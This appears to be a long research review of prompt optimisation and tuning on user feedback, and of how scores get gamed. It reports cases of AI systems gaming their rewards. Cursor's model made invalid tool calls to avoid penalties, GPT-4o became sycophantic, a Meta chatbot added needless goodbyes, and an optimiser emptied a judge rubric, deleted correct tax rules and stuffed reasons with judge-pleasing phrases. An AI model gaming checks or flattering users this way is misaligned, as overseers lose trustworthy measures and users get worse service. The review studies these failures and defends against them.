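| PhaseEvo, accuracy only | 0.720 | 0.407 |
| PromptBreeder, accuracy only | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Two goals, all final weight on accuracy | 0.710 | 0.440 |
| Two goals, equal final weights | 0.610 | 0.933 |

(The paper's text assigns the weight in the third row to safety, but the scores make sense only if it is on accuracy.) On sentiment analysis, PromptBreeder matched the two-goal search on both measures without optimizing for safety. On an animal classification task, it was one point more accurate and three points less safe. Adding safety as a goal therefore mattered mainly where accurate prompts tended to be unsafe.

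Among the top five prompts for orthography, a small change in the weights also changes which one ranks first. The first has an accuracy of 0.61 and a safety score of 0.933, and the second has 0.64 and 0.900. Raising the weight on accuracy from 0.50 to 0.53 reverses their order. With 50 test cases for accuracy and 150 for safety, neither difference is reliable, so a person may as well choose between the two by reading some outputs.

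These results don't show that the method beats a plain weighted sum, because the baselines optimized only for accuracy. Sinha and colleagues did compare search orders, and at equal weights, finishing one goal before starting the next gave an average score of 0.843 across the pool of prompts, compared with 0.681 for tuning the goals in parallel and 0.516 for switching goals after every revision. The same kind of LLM judge both guided the search for safety and produced the final safety scores, so the safety gains lack independent confirmation. The experiments also used models that are now very old, such as GPT-3.5.

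*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) optimises prompts for privacy and usefulness on several tasks, including PUPA. It uses a separate judge for each goal. One counts the personal details left in a query, and the other compares the answer to the original query with the answer to the anonymised one. With separate scores, a builder can apply any of the combination rules afterwards or set a gate on leakage.

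### Scores that rise while something else gets worse

Evidence that a model can exploit a score without any change to its weights predates most of these experiments. Wahi cites two 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues, one on feedback within a conversation and the other on models that repeatedly refine their own output. Such refinement affects the current answer, but a tuned prompt carries the same exploit into every later conversation, so a small flaw in the score can do more damage.

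Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, measured how the choice of score affects safety. They used TextGrad to tune a system prompt for GPT-4.1 over 50 steps, training only on harmful requests and scoring the replies with reward models. They then used a separate classifier and some fixed rules to measure how often the model replied harmfully to 300 other requests.

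| Score that the optimiser pursued | Harmful replies before tuning | Highest rate during tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, from one reward model | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness, from the same reward model | 8% | 27% |
| Score from another reward model, less tied to safety | 8% | 24% |

The optimiser's instructions didn't mention safety in any of these runs. With the first score, the optimiser added safety instructions to the prompt after the first batch of requests, and the score rose, probably because the reward model already counted refusing harmful requests as helpful. The other two scores don't seem to have rewarded such refusals, and harmful replies roughly tripled while both scores rose.

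The highest of 50 readings will overstate the danger somewhat. With 300 test requests and a true rate of 8%, luck alone could lift the peak by three or four percentage points, but not by 16. A bigger limitation is that an ordinary product receives few harmful requests, so these rates don't predict what would happen at the electronics shop. They show that two scores with similar names can produce prompts with very different safety, and that a builder would discover the difference only by measuring harm separately. Zhao and colleagues also found that manipulated feedback can make tuned prompts much less safe.

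### Auditing a judge before training

A builder could audit a judge for weaknesses before optimising against it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how well such an audit predicts what goes wrong. They trained the weights of a small model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only reward source and a hidden answer checker to measure correctness. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 kinds of worthless answer.

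The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The judge's error rates alone identified the first weakness it exploited in only six of those 12. The prediction was right in all 12 when Lyu and colleagues multiplied each error rate by how often the starting model already gave that kind of answer. With $N$ replies per training step, the expected number of undeserved rewards from a weakness is

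$$N \times (\text{how often the model gives that answer}) \times (\text{how often the judge accepts it})$$

Suppose a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, but the model gives the first in 0.5% of replies and the second in 2%. In 256 replies, the first earns about 1.2 undeserved rewards and the second about 3.1, so the model will probably learn to give the second kind first. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training in ten further runs, and nine were correct.

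An audit of the judge alone is still useful. It separated weaknesses that the model went on to exploit from those it didn't almost as well as the product did (0.937 against 0.974, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It was much less reliable at predicting which weakness the model would exploit first. In several runs, the model later switched to a different weakness that the judge accepted even more often.

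Exploitation occurred only in runs on difficult problems, where an honest attempt seldom earned a reward. The original model gave worthless answers of these kinds only 19 times in 174,760 replies, so the experimenters first trained it to give them more often. In control runs without this initial training, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps.

For prompt tuning, this suggests grading a sample of the starting prompt's real replies, sorting the bad ones by type, and fixing the judge first on the types that are both common and likely to pass. The prediction may carry over imperfectly because training on rewards can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally, while a reflection model that reads the judge's comments can write an instruction that makes a very rare kind of reply standard in one step.

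## Live tests of models tuned on user reactions

The experiments so far used benchmarks, classifiers or other models to measure quality. A company can also give a tuned system to real users and see how they react. In the two main public cases, Meta and OpenAI changed a model's weights, not its prompt. These cases are evidence about what tuning on user reactions rewards, but any conclusion about prompt tuning is an inference.

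The problems found in models tuned on user reactions may also appear in prompts tuned on the same signal, though they may be much larger or smaller. Users' reactions favour the same replies whether training or a prompt produced them, and it is easy to write a prompt line that encourages the behaviours that caused trouble, such as flattery. But training can strengthen a habit gradually over thousands of steps, whereas a prompt optimiser tries far fewer versions, and people can read the one it picks.

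### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a small Llama model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. They used a million replies and raised the share with hearts from the natural 0.1% to 10%. Given one reply with a heart and one without, both from later conversations, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

They then checked whether the scores predicted what users would do. For ten versions of the chatbot, they averaged the model's scores over the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with changes in how often users gave hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. Nobody had optimised those ten versions for hearts, so the check couldn't show what would happen once a model was trained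 to raise the score.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger Llama model, changing the weight given to predicted hearts but keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from a random group of users.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted heart score (offline) | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
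| Change in hearts (live) | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score (offline) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts (offline) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At these rates, a million replies would get about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 and 1,280 for the other two versions. The larger increase can't plausibly be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain, because $p$ rises from 0.034 to about 0.08 if each user's reactions are correlated as in the earlier sample-size example.

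The predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, both within the margin of error of the live increases, so the model still predicted hearts after its score was used as the training target. The problem was the weak relationship between hearts and helpfulness.

The helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Absolute differences are easier to interpret. On the scale that this kind of reward model uses, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply roughly 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests. The score is an offline estimate, so the experiment doesn't show whether live users found the replies less helpful.

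The goodbyes come from users' habit of ending conversations with a heart. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. A satisfying conversation can lead to both a farewell and a heart, but the scoring model learned only that the two go together. Training on its scores made the chatbot end conversations. The version with the highest heart weight sometimes said goodbye after every unclear message, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

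Farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. If a reply with "bye" earns twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Banning the word "bye" would therefore leave most of the training's effects in place, including a preference for cheerfulness that came from a model that was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

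Han and colleagues propose optimising for hearts only among replies with a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the scores together. This would stop hearts from making up for a needless goodbye, provided that the helpfulness model recognises it as needless. They left this for future work and instead lowered the weight on hearts to limit the damage. They saw no reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, because the chatbot didn't repeat its farewells within a conversation, but the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled.

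### Other rewards from live users

A separate Meta product, the chat characters in *CharacterFlywheel*, had the same problem with thumbs-up reactions. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. They also often left the chatbot's early clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on these reactions favoured long answers over questions. The team used predictions of thumbs-up reactions only to help choose training examples, not as a direct reward.

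One of the team's eight public releases failed its live test. Before the release, a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, well above the 50% to 65% of successful releases. On prompts from internal testing, it preferred the new version only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged barely changed. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between win rates on the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The 65% limit rests mainly on one failure, but anyone tuning a prompt against a judge can easily check whether a gain also appears on a second set of questions from a different source.

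The coding tool Cursor continuously trains its model on user reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that can update the model's weights every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The model also learned to exploit two gaps in the reward. At first, the team discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a software tool, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

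Tuning on Meta's heart score made the model ask fewer questions, while tuning on Cursor's reward made it ask more. The effect depended on how each score treated replies that postponed the answer. A prompt optimiser could exploit a similar gap in a metric by adding one instruction, such as "Ask for confirmation before editing". Builders should therefore track both the rate and the number of cases used to calculate it.

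### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses pleased users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in some detail how the update passed review. Training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals and later called that the wrong decision.

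The live test could not independently check the new reward, because OpenAI's A/B tests also look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on votes increases flattery, and an A/B test that counts votes then shows an improvement.

OpenAI is less certain about the causes. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, including the new reward, better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, looked beneficial separately but may have produced sycophancy together. It believes they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Neither this account nor OpenAI's earlier statement includes a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward. The A/B test probably compared the whole update with the old model, in which case it couldn't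 separate the causes either. The episode therefore shows that OpenAI's tests missed a serious change in behaviour, but not how much of that change came from the votes.

OpenAI first edited the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April, to reduce the sycophancy quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the edit was meant to remove much of the harm, which suggests that wording can influence sycophancy considerably, but it published no measurements of how well the edit worked.

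In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a November 2025 New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (reprinted in Khaleej Times), cites four employees who said that users of the new version were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Return visits alone would be a poor measure of long-term satisfaction, because a metric based on daily return would have favoured the update for the same reason that the team objected to it.

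OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good. These changes address the gap more directly than reweighting user feedback would. OpenAI did not say in either statement whether it had kept the thumbs reward or what weight the reward would have.

### A bug that improved Bing's numbers

A metric can reward bad service even if nobody optimises for it. The 2012 paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

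Because Bing had assigned users at random, the bug almost certainly caused both increases. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results had become less relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had set its share of all search queries and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team relying on these short-term numbers would have had a reason to keep the bug.

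Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The design of an experiment sets the number of users in each arm, so that number can't measure success. Queries per session should fall if people find answers faster, but they can also fall because people give up. Sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back, and Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for experiments.

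The same split applies to a chatbot. The electronics shop's assistant would receive more messages per conversation if it always left out half the answer. Counting separate visits instead would avoid rewarding that, but it could still reward flattery, which can also bring people back. Bing's choice works best for a product that people revisit mainly because it solved their last problem.

### Live tests of tuned prompts

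Few companies have published live tests of automatically tuned prompts. The most detailed is by Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, who tuned the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. They ran eight cycles, each with four steps:

1. A group of AI agents analysed conversations under the current prompt, ran code to count recurring problems, and wrote new prompts to fix them.
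2. Clinical experts reviewed the new prompts, and between one and three went forward.
3. Random groups of users received either the current prompt or one of the new ones for about 48 hours.
4. The company excluded any prompt that did worse on automated checks for safety violations or sycophancy. From the rest, it adopted the one with the largest increase in next-day retention, or kept the current prompt if none had increased it.

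Seven cycles produced a new prompt, but only two of the seven gains were convincing on their own. The measured gains compound to 29.4%, which is too high because each cycle's winner was the best of a few noisy results. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much of each gain was real by shrinking it toward 1.02%, the average effect of all 19 candidates, with the same calculation that Hu and Tang use for a winner's lead. The estimated spread of the candidates' true effects was 1.88 points. In the last cycle, a measured gain of 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07 points shrinks to 2.53%. The corrected total is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

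That interval treats the average and the spread as known, but 19 noisy results are too few to estimate them precisely. The average has a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points, so the true average could be zero, in which case the same calculation gives a total of about 8%. Retention probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Slingshot also kept no group on the original prompt, so no test directly compares the first prompt with the last.

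Retention is only a proxy for mental health. Zhu and colleagues defend using it by citing research in which more engaged Ash users also improved more on a depression questionnaire. This is only an association, and people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using an app. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that symptoms and the quality of the relationship between user and chatbot matter more, but take too long to measure in each cycle.

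In the fourth cycle, a prompt meant to make replies shorter had an acceptable retention result but failed the sycophancy check.

| Prompt | Safety violations | Sycophantic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 0.018% | 2.72% |
| Shorter replies | 0.010% | 13.78% |
| Prompt that the company adopted | 0.014% | 2.41% |

This is the best direct evidence that the GPT-4o problem can arise through a prompt. One edit multiplied sycophancy by five, and a test that measured only retention and safety violations could have missed the increase. The experiment doesn't show that tuning for retention generally makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7% in the prompts the company adopted, although the check helped to keep it there. One of the two convincing gains in retention came from a change labelled "Honest over agreeable", so users don't always reward flattery.

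*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a larger live test of a new system for digital presenters on the shopping platform Taobao Live, with nearly two million visitors. Visitors viewed more product pages on average with the new system. But it differed from the old one in its model, surrounding software and request routing, so the result can't be used to estimate the effect of a prompt alone. Page views can also rise without shoppers being happier, as happened with searches on Bing.

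### What short tests miss

With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance and in the version they receive. If hearts rise in the group that receives the new version by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the rise. This avoids a problem with Meta's earlier retention regression, in which users who gave hearts may have already differed from other users. But as Kohavi (2016) notes, experiments show which variant won without showing why. Han and colleagues had to read replies and search their training data to find the reason for the goodbyes.

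A randomized test also can't measure an outcome that nobody recorded, so OpenAI would have had no figure for sycophancy even if it had run its A/B test on ten times as many users.

Early results are often misleading, even for the outcome under test. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that, when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of results after three weeks. As more data arrives, the estimate drifts back towards zero, which can look like users getting used to the change. Effects can also really change over time, for example when people try a new feature out of curiosity, but Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which this turned a significant gain into a significant loss, or the reverse. That is reassuring for web pages, but it may not hold for a chatbot whose users come to rely on it emotionally.

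Running a test for longer doesn't always make it more precise. For sessions per user at Bing, the margin of error hardly shrank over 31 days, because differences between users grew along with the amount of data. Detecting a small effect on such a metric takes more users per day. Longer tests can still catch delayed effects, and Kohavi and colleagues recommend at least a week because behaviour varies by day of the week. Slingshot's 48-hour tests can't average over a full week, though each new prompt ran at the same time as the current one.

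One test can also affect the next. After a 47-day experiment at Bing, the two groups kept behaving differently for about three weeks, and after a bug that gave users a very bad experience, the difference lasted more than three months. A company that tests successive prompts on the same groups could mistake the old prompt's after-effects for the new prompt's results. Reassigning users for each test, as Slingshot does, spreads those after-effects evenly across the new groups.

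The most direct way to measure slow effects is to keep a small random group on the original prompt for months. Slingshot's policy rules this out when staff strongly believe the original prompt is worse. That is understandable for a mental-health product, but the belief is based partly on short tests, and a long comparison would check whether their results hold up. A headphone shop has less reason to object. It could keep 5% of customers on the original prompt for three months, have staff grade replies from both groups, and compare returns and complaints as well as ratings.

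## Case reports from prompt-tuning loops in production

Companies also tune prompts as part of ordinary work, usually with no comparison group. Reports from this work can show how a score went wrong and who noticed, but not how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the most detailed of these reports, describes several months of tuning prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code grading. The six rounds of judge calibration described in an earlier section come from the same project.

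### The loop and where it failed

The project used ten evaluation suites, each a set of test cases with reference answers. One suite has 100 contracts to edit, another has 47 contracts to analyse, and a third has 54 code repositories to grade. Each of the other seven has 9 to 19 cases and covers a single compliance question, such as whether a clause belongs in that type of contract. Every case in these seven gets separate scores for the verdict on the clause, the extract quoted as evidence and the reason given.

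Wahi split the work of tuning between a coordinating agent, which can run tests and change files, and three language models that can only read and write text.

1. The coordinator runs the current prompt on the training cases.
2. A "Critic" model reads the failures and diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest wording.
3. An "Optimizer" model drafts a small edit to the prompt.
4. The coordinator runs mechanical checks on the edit.
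5. A "Teacher" model reads the edit and judges whether it is concise, workable and likely to generalise.
6. If the edit passes both reviews, the coordinator applies it and runs the training cases again. If the pass rate has fallen, it restores the old prompt.

In symbols, let $S$ be the current prompt, $p$ the edit and $S \oplus p$ the edited prompt. $M(p)$ and $T(p)$ are 1 if the edit passes the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review, and $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. The coordinator applies the edit only if $M(p) = T(p) = 1$, and keeps it only if

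$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

The failures fall into four groups according to the part of the measurement that was wrong. (Wahi counts eleven failures, although the catalogue has twelve entries.)

| Source of the error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Judge | Ranked a stray semicolon above an illegal 36-month contract term; failed a correct reason because it lacked a stock phrase |
| Scoring code | Gave a default score to unreadable output; crashed on correct answers in an unexpected format |
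| Labels | Recorded violations as compliant; demanded an answer that no honest analysis would produce |
| Optimiser | Copied the judge's favourite vocabulary; fitted a judge to 15 repositories |

Reference answers also leaked to the model under test in some early runs, which raised the reported pass rate on the 47-contract suite to 100%, compared with 68.1% in clean conditions.

### An empty rubric that won

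The strangest failure happened in an early prototype that tuned the code-quality judge, whose scores were off by an average of 0.96 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

1. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a short placeholder.
2. With no rubric to follow, the judge wrote loose prose and left out the rating fields.
3. The code that reads the ratings hit an error, and a fallback entered a 3 for every quality.
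4. The average error fell to 0.92, so the loop promoted the empty prompt.

Here an optimiser found the same kind of judge as in the earlier example, one that gives everything a 3. A score of 3 is never more than two points from the right answer, while the working judge gave many 4s and 5s to code that deserved less. Wahi reports that only a human audit caught the mistake.

Counting each unreadable output as the largest possible error would have prevented this. That error is at least two points on this scale, so the empty prompt would have scored 2 or worse and come last. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser at LinkedIn that rewrites judge prompts to match human labels. The optimiser follows a similar rule, counting unreadable outputs as wrong, but the paper still lists "parse-failure inflation" among three recurring problems in runs that failed to improve.

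The stricter rule needs some care because an output can be missing for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In some of LinkedIn's tests, the model provider's rate limits blocked 5% to 30% of cases, which the team had to retry. Builders should therefore report the number of unreadable outputs next to the score and investigate any sudden change.

### Correct rules that the optimiser deleted

In a compliance suite, the error was in the labels. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as violations or not, and a program converted their records into reference answers. The program labelled a clause compliant whenever the record lacked a particular string, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

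One agreement lacked tax clauses required by law in its jurisdiction, but the program labelled it compliant. The model under test correctly flagged the missing clauses, and the judge, following the label, counted this as a false alarm. To eliminate the false alarm, the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse at its job.

Held-out cases would probably not have revealed this, because the same program would have labelled them too. An easy safeguard is to have a model compare each label with the reviewer's written comment before tuning starts and send any contradictions to a person.

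An optimiser that can inspect the data may also find such conflicts during tuning. Lu and colleagues built one that writes and runs its own analysis code. In one run, it found that people had passed several outputs with meaningless commuting areas, such as the area within commuting distance of the United States, so it added a new rule to the judge's prompt. I would want a person to make that decision, since an optimiser can't determine whether the label or the rule is wrong.

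### Reasons in the judge's own words

For each compliance case, a judge compared the model's reason with the human reviewer's, giving a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every reason began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding defects did not change.

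The evidence doesn't quite establish Wahi's claim that the whole gain was camouflage. Precision in finding defects measures the verdicts, and nobody independently graded the reasons. The same kind of judge had also been failing sound reasons because they lacked a stock phrase, so the true share of sound reasons could have been well above 23.1% under both prompts.

The two rates also seem to be based on different numbers of cases. The compliance suites have at most 19 cases, and no single total up to 19 could produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. The rates could be 3 of 13 and 12 of 15, for example. Part of the rise may come from a change in which cases the judge graded.

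A builder who suspects that the preamble raised the pass rate can delete it from the outputs and have the judge grade them again. If the pass rate drops back, the preamble produced the gain. Human grades for a few dozen reasons from each prompt would then show whether either set was good.

### Correct extracts that failed

Code can also misjudge good answers. To score extracts, Wahi used the Jaccard index, which divides the words that two passages share by all the words that appear in either:

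$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of words in the model's extract and $B$ is the set in the reviewer's. An extract passed if $J$ was at least 0.5. Models and people often quote only the sentence that matters, or replace the middle of a long clause with an ellipsis. Many such extracts fell below the threshold even though human readers considered them correct.

Suppose the reviewer marked a clause of 60 different words, 35 in a standard preamble and 25 in the sentence that breaks the rules.

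| The model quotes | $J$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the offending sentence | 25/60 = 0.42 | Fail |
| Only the preamble | 35/60 = 0.58 | Pass |
| The whole clause and 50 other words | 60/110 = 0.55 | Pass |

An optimiser using this metric would probably prompt the model to quote more text, whether or not readers want it. Dividing by the length of the extract instead would favour extracts that are too short, since a single correct word would score 1. A better rule would have reviewers mark the sentence that matters, require the extract to contain most of it, and limit the extract's length.

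### Checks that a model can't overrule

Wahi's remedy was to keep the LLM judges but take the final decision away from them. An edit that fails a mechanical check is out, even if the Teacher model approves it. There are four such checks:

- The edit adds at most one example.
- It changes at most two instructions, or five if the Critic has asked for a larger restructuring.
- It doesn't tell the model to read files, search the web or run commands.
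- The edited prompt still loads properly, and the output format it asks for is unchanged.

Other teams use similar designs. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a loop for extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries. The loop accepts a rewritten prompt only if the output keeps the same fields, field names and permitted values. After two rounds, disagreements between one version of the prompt and the others fell from 547 to 75 in the groups of cases the loop targeted. The outputs became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because the other versions may have been wrong. In *FAPO* (2026), a separate reviewer checks that a change doesn't leak data or alter the scorer before the system runs again.

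Examples are especially risky because an optimiser can copy a test case into the prompt almost word for word. Wahi requires every new example to use invented names, reconstruct a general pattern instead of quoting a case, and state the principle behind the answer. The Teacher, a language model, also rejects edits that share about ten consecutive words with a training case, though a few lines of code could check this more reliably.

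Banning all specific details would be too strict, because real policies contain specific numbers. A 12-month limit that the optimiser adds because a published standard sets one will hold for new contracts, but the same limit may not hold if the optimiser added it because three failing cases happened to exceed it. The wording could be identical in both cases, so somebody has to check where the number came from.

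Mechanical checks can also cause failures. To prevent leaks, Wahi removed the tested model's access to files, but the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file, and four cases timed out. An instruction to skip the file, added at the end of the section, fixed only two of them. Moving that instruction to the top and stating that it took priority fixed all four. Tuned prompts tend to accumulate rules, so a later rule that contradicts an earlier one may have no effect.

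In the run on 100 contracts, the three language models used about 15,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for the checks, while testing the prompt used about 45 million. Extra reviews of an edit therefore add far fewer tokens than a larger test set does.

### Thirteen rejections and reversions

Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counted 13 occasions on which a safeguard rejected or reversed a change.

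| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The model passed an unpassable case | 1 |

This total overstates how well the automatic checks performed. It includes the empty rubric, which the loop promoted and a person caught. It also includes the two edits with too many examples, which occurred because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per edit while the check allowed one. Excluding these three events leaves ten.

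The Teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate. With about fifty iterations, that is roughly one approved edit in eight, or more if some iterations produced no approved edit. In the worst case, the pass rate dropped from 88.9% to 33.3%. If this was the nine-case suite, which had the same starting rate in clean conditions, the number of passes fell from eight to three. The Teacher evaluates an edit without access to the outputs it leads to, so the edited prompt must be tested even when a capable model has approved it.

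Some of the other reversals may have been unnecessary. Rerunning an unchanged prompt could shift the result by one case, and the rule restored the old prompt after a drop of one case. The rule can also miss damage when an edit fixes as many cases as it breaks. Mitra and Mahmud found that a net change of one case could hide as many as 17 changed outcomes. The coordinator could list every case that went from pass to fail and have a person review the serious ones.

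Wahi now deliberately includes unpassable cases, called canaries, to detect whether a model has seen the reference answers. The idea came from a mistake in the 47-contract suite, where one reference answer required the model to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would do that, so a perfect score suggested that the model had seen the answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds that a pass is only a reason to investigate, since it could be a coincidence or a bug, and that these cases don't belong in the main quality score. I think they should also stay out of the training cases. An unpassable case fails every time, so the Critic would keep receiving it and the Optimizer might eventually write a rule to satisfy it.

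The safeguards would probably not have stopped all four failures above. The format check or stricter handling of unreadable output would have caught the empty rubric. But deleting the tax rules and adding the preamble each raised the training score without breaking a mechanical rule, so only the Teacher, itself a language model, could have stopped them. The overlap threshold is a fault in the metric, which no check on edits can repair. Wahi acknowledges that three of the catalogued failures have no mechanical remedy.

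### How much the held-out cases show

Before tuning starts, the coordinator sets aside about a fifth of the cases and leaves this split unchanged. The three language models never see the held-out cases, and the coordinator reads only the overall pass rate on them. If the training rate rises and the held-out rate doesn't, the coordinator records a warning.

Wahi skips this step for the seven of ten suites that have fewer than 20 cases. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the project that supports a claim about new cases.

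The prompt passed nine more training cases but only two more held-out ones, which makes the similarity of the two numbers less impressive. If those two were the only held-out cases that changed, there would be a one-in-four chance that both were gains even if the edit had no real effect. The result is consistent with a real improvement of about 10 points or a much smaller one. An LLM judge graded both sets, so a prompt overfitted to the judge's grading would also have improved on both. None of the safeguards intervened in this run, so it isn't evidence that they work.

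A held-out set also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. Wahi notes that even a single overall score passes information to the optimiser if it repeatedly influences which prompt to keep or when to stop. A team that checks the held-out rate after every iteration therefore needs another set for the final test.

The case report is also limited by having one author, models from one family, and pass rates from single runs. It provides no public code, no comparison with a loop that lacked the safeguards, and no full account of how much the prompts improved, which Wahi leaves to a companion paper. It can't show how common these failures are or how much the safeguards reduce them. But readers can easily verify the mechanisms without trusting the numbers, for example by testing whether their own scoring code gives a broken prompt a middling grade.

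### Judges tuned against human labels

Reports from other companies are more positive, particularly where the score is based on human labels. At LinkedIn, Lu and colleagues tuned 13 judges in three products, including an assistant for recruiters. Their optimiser returns to the best earlier prompt whenever the score drops and can enforce a minimum on a second measure. Of 78 runs, 71 improved the judge, seven made little difference, and none ended with a lower score than the starting prompt.

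The last of these results follows from the design. The optimiser scores the starting prompt first and returns whichever prompt scored best on the validation cases, so the final prompt can't score lower than the starting one on those cases. When Lu and colleagues removed the automatic return to earlier prompts, the average result didn't change by more than chance would explain. They describe this feature as protection against bad runs rather than a source of improvement.

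They split a validation batch of 130 cases in half to see how well the gains carried over. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

| Judge | LinkedIn's optimiser, first half | Second half | GEPA, first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment type | 0.820 | 0.377 | 0.480 | 0.691 |
| Job location | 0.845 | 0.594 | 0.456 | 0.173 |
| Unsound inference | 0.895 | 0.979 | 0.808 | 0.947 |

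On employment type, LinkedIn's optimiser looked much better than GEPA on one half of the batch and much worse on the other. Lu and colleagues treat the second half as held out, but they seem to have split the batch after tuning. If so, the optimisers had already used both halves to choose their prompts, and the large gaps mainly show how unreliable results from 65 cases are. A cleaner test used public data on bank customers' messages, with held-out cases that no method had used. Kappa was 0.791 for the starting prompt, 0.816 after tuning with GEPA and 0.927 after tuning with LinkedIn's optimiser.

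In the same project, accuracy was a misleading metric for the job-location judge because about 78% of the labels were the same. TextGrad optimised for accuracy and reached about 0.87 on its own score, but the finished prompt's kappa was −0.057, slightly worse than chance.

Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* has the largest held-out test set of these reports, with 11,000 examples. Its judge decides whether a source document supports a statement. TextGrad didn't improve the judge until the team trained it on a subset where it was too lenient and set a heavier penalty for wrongful approvals than for wrongful rejections.

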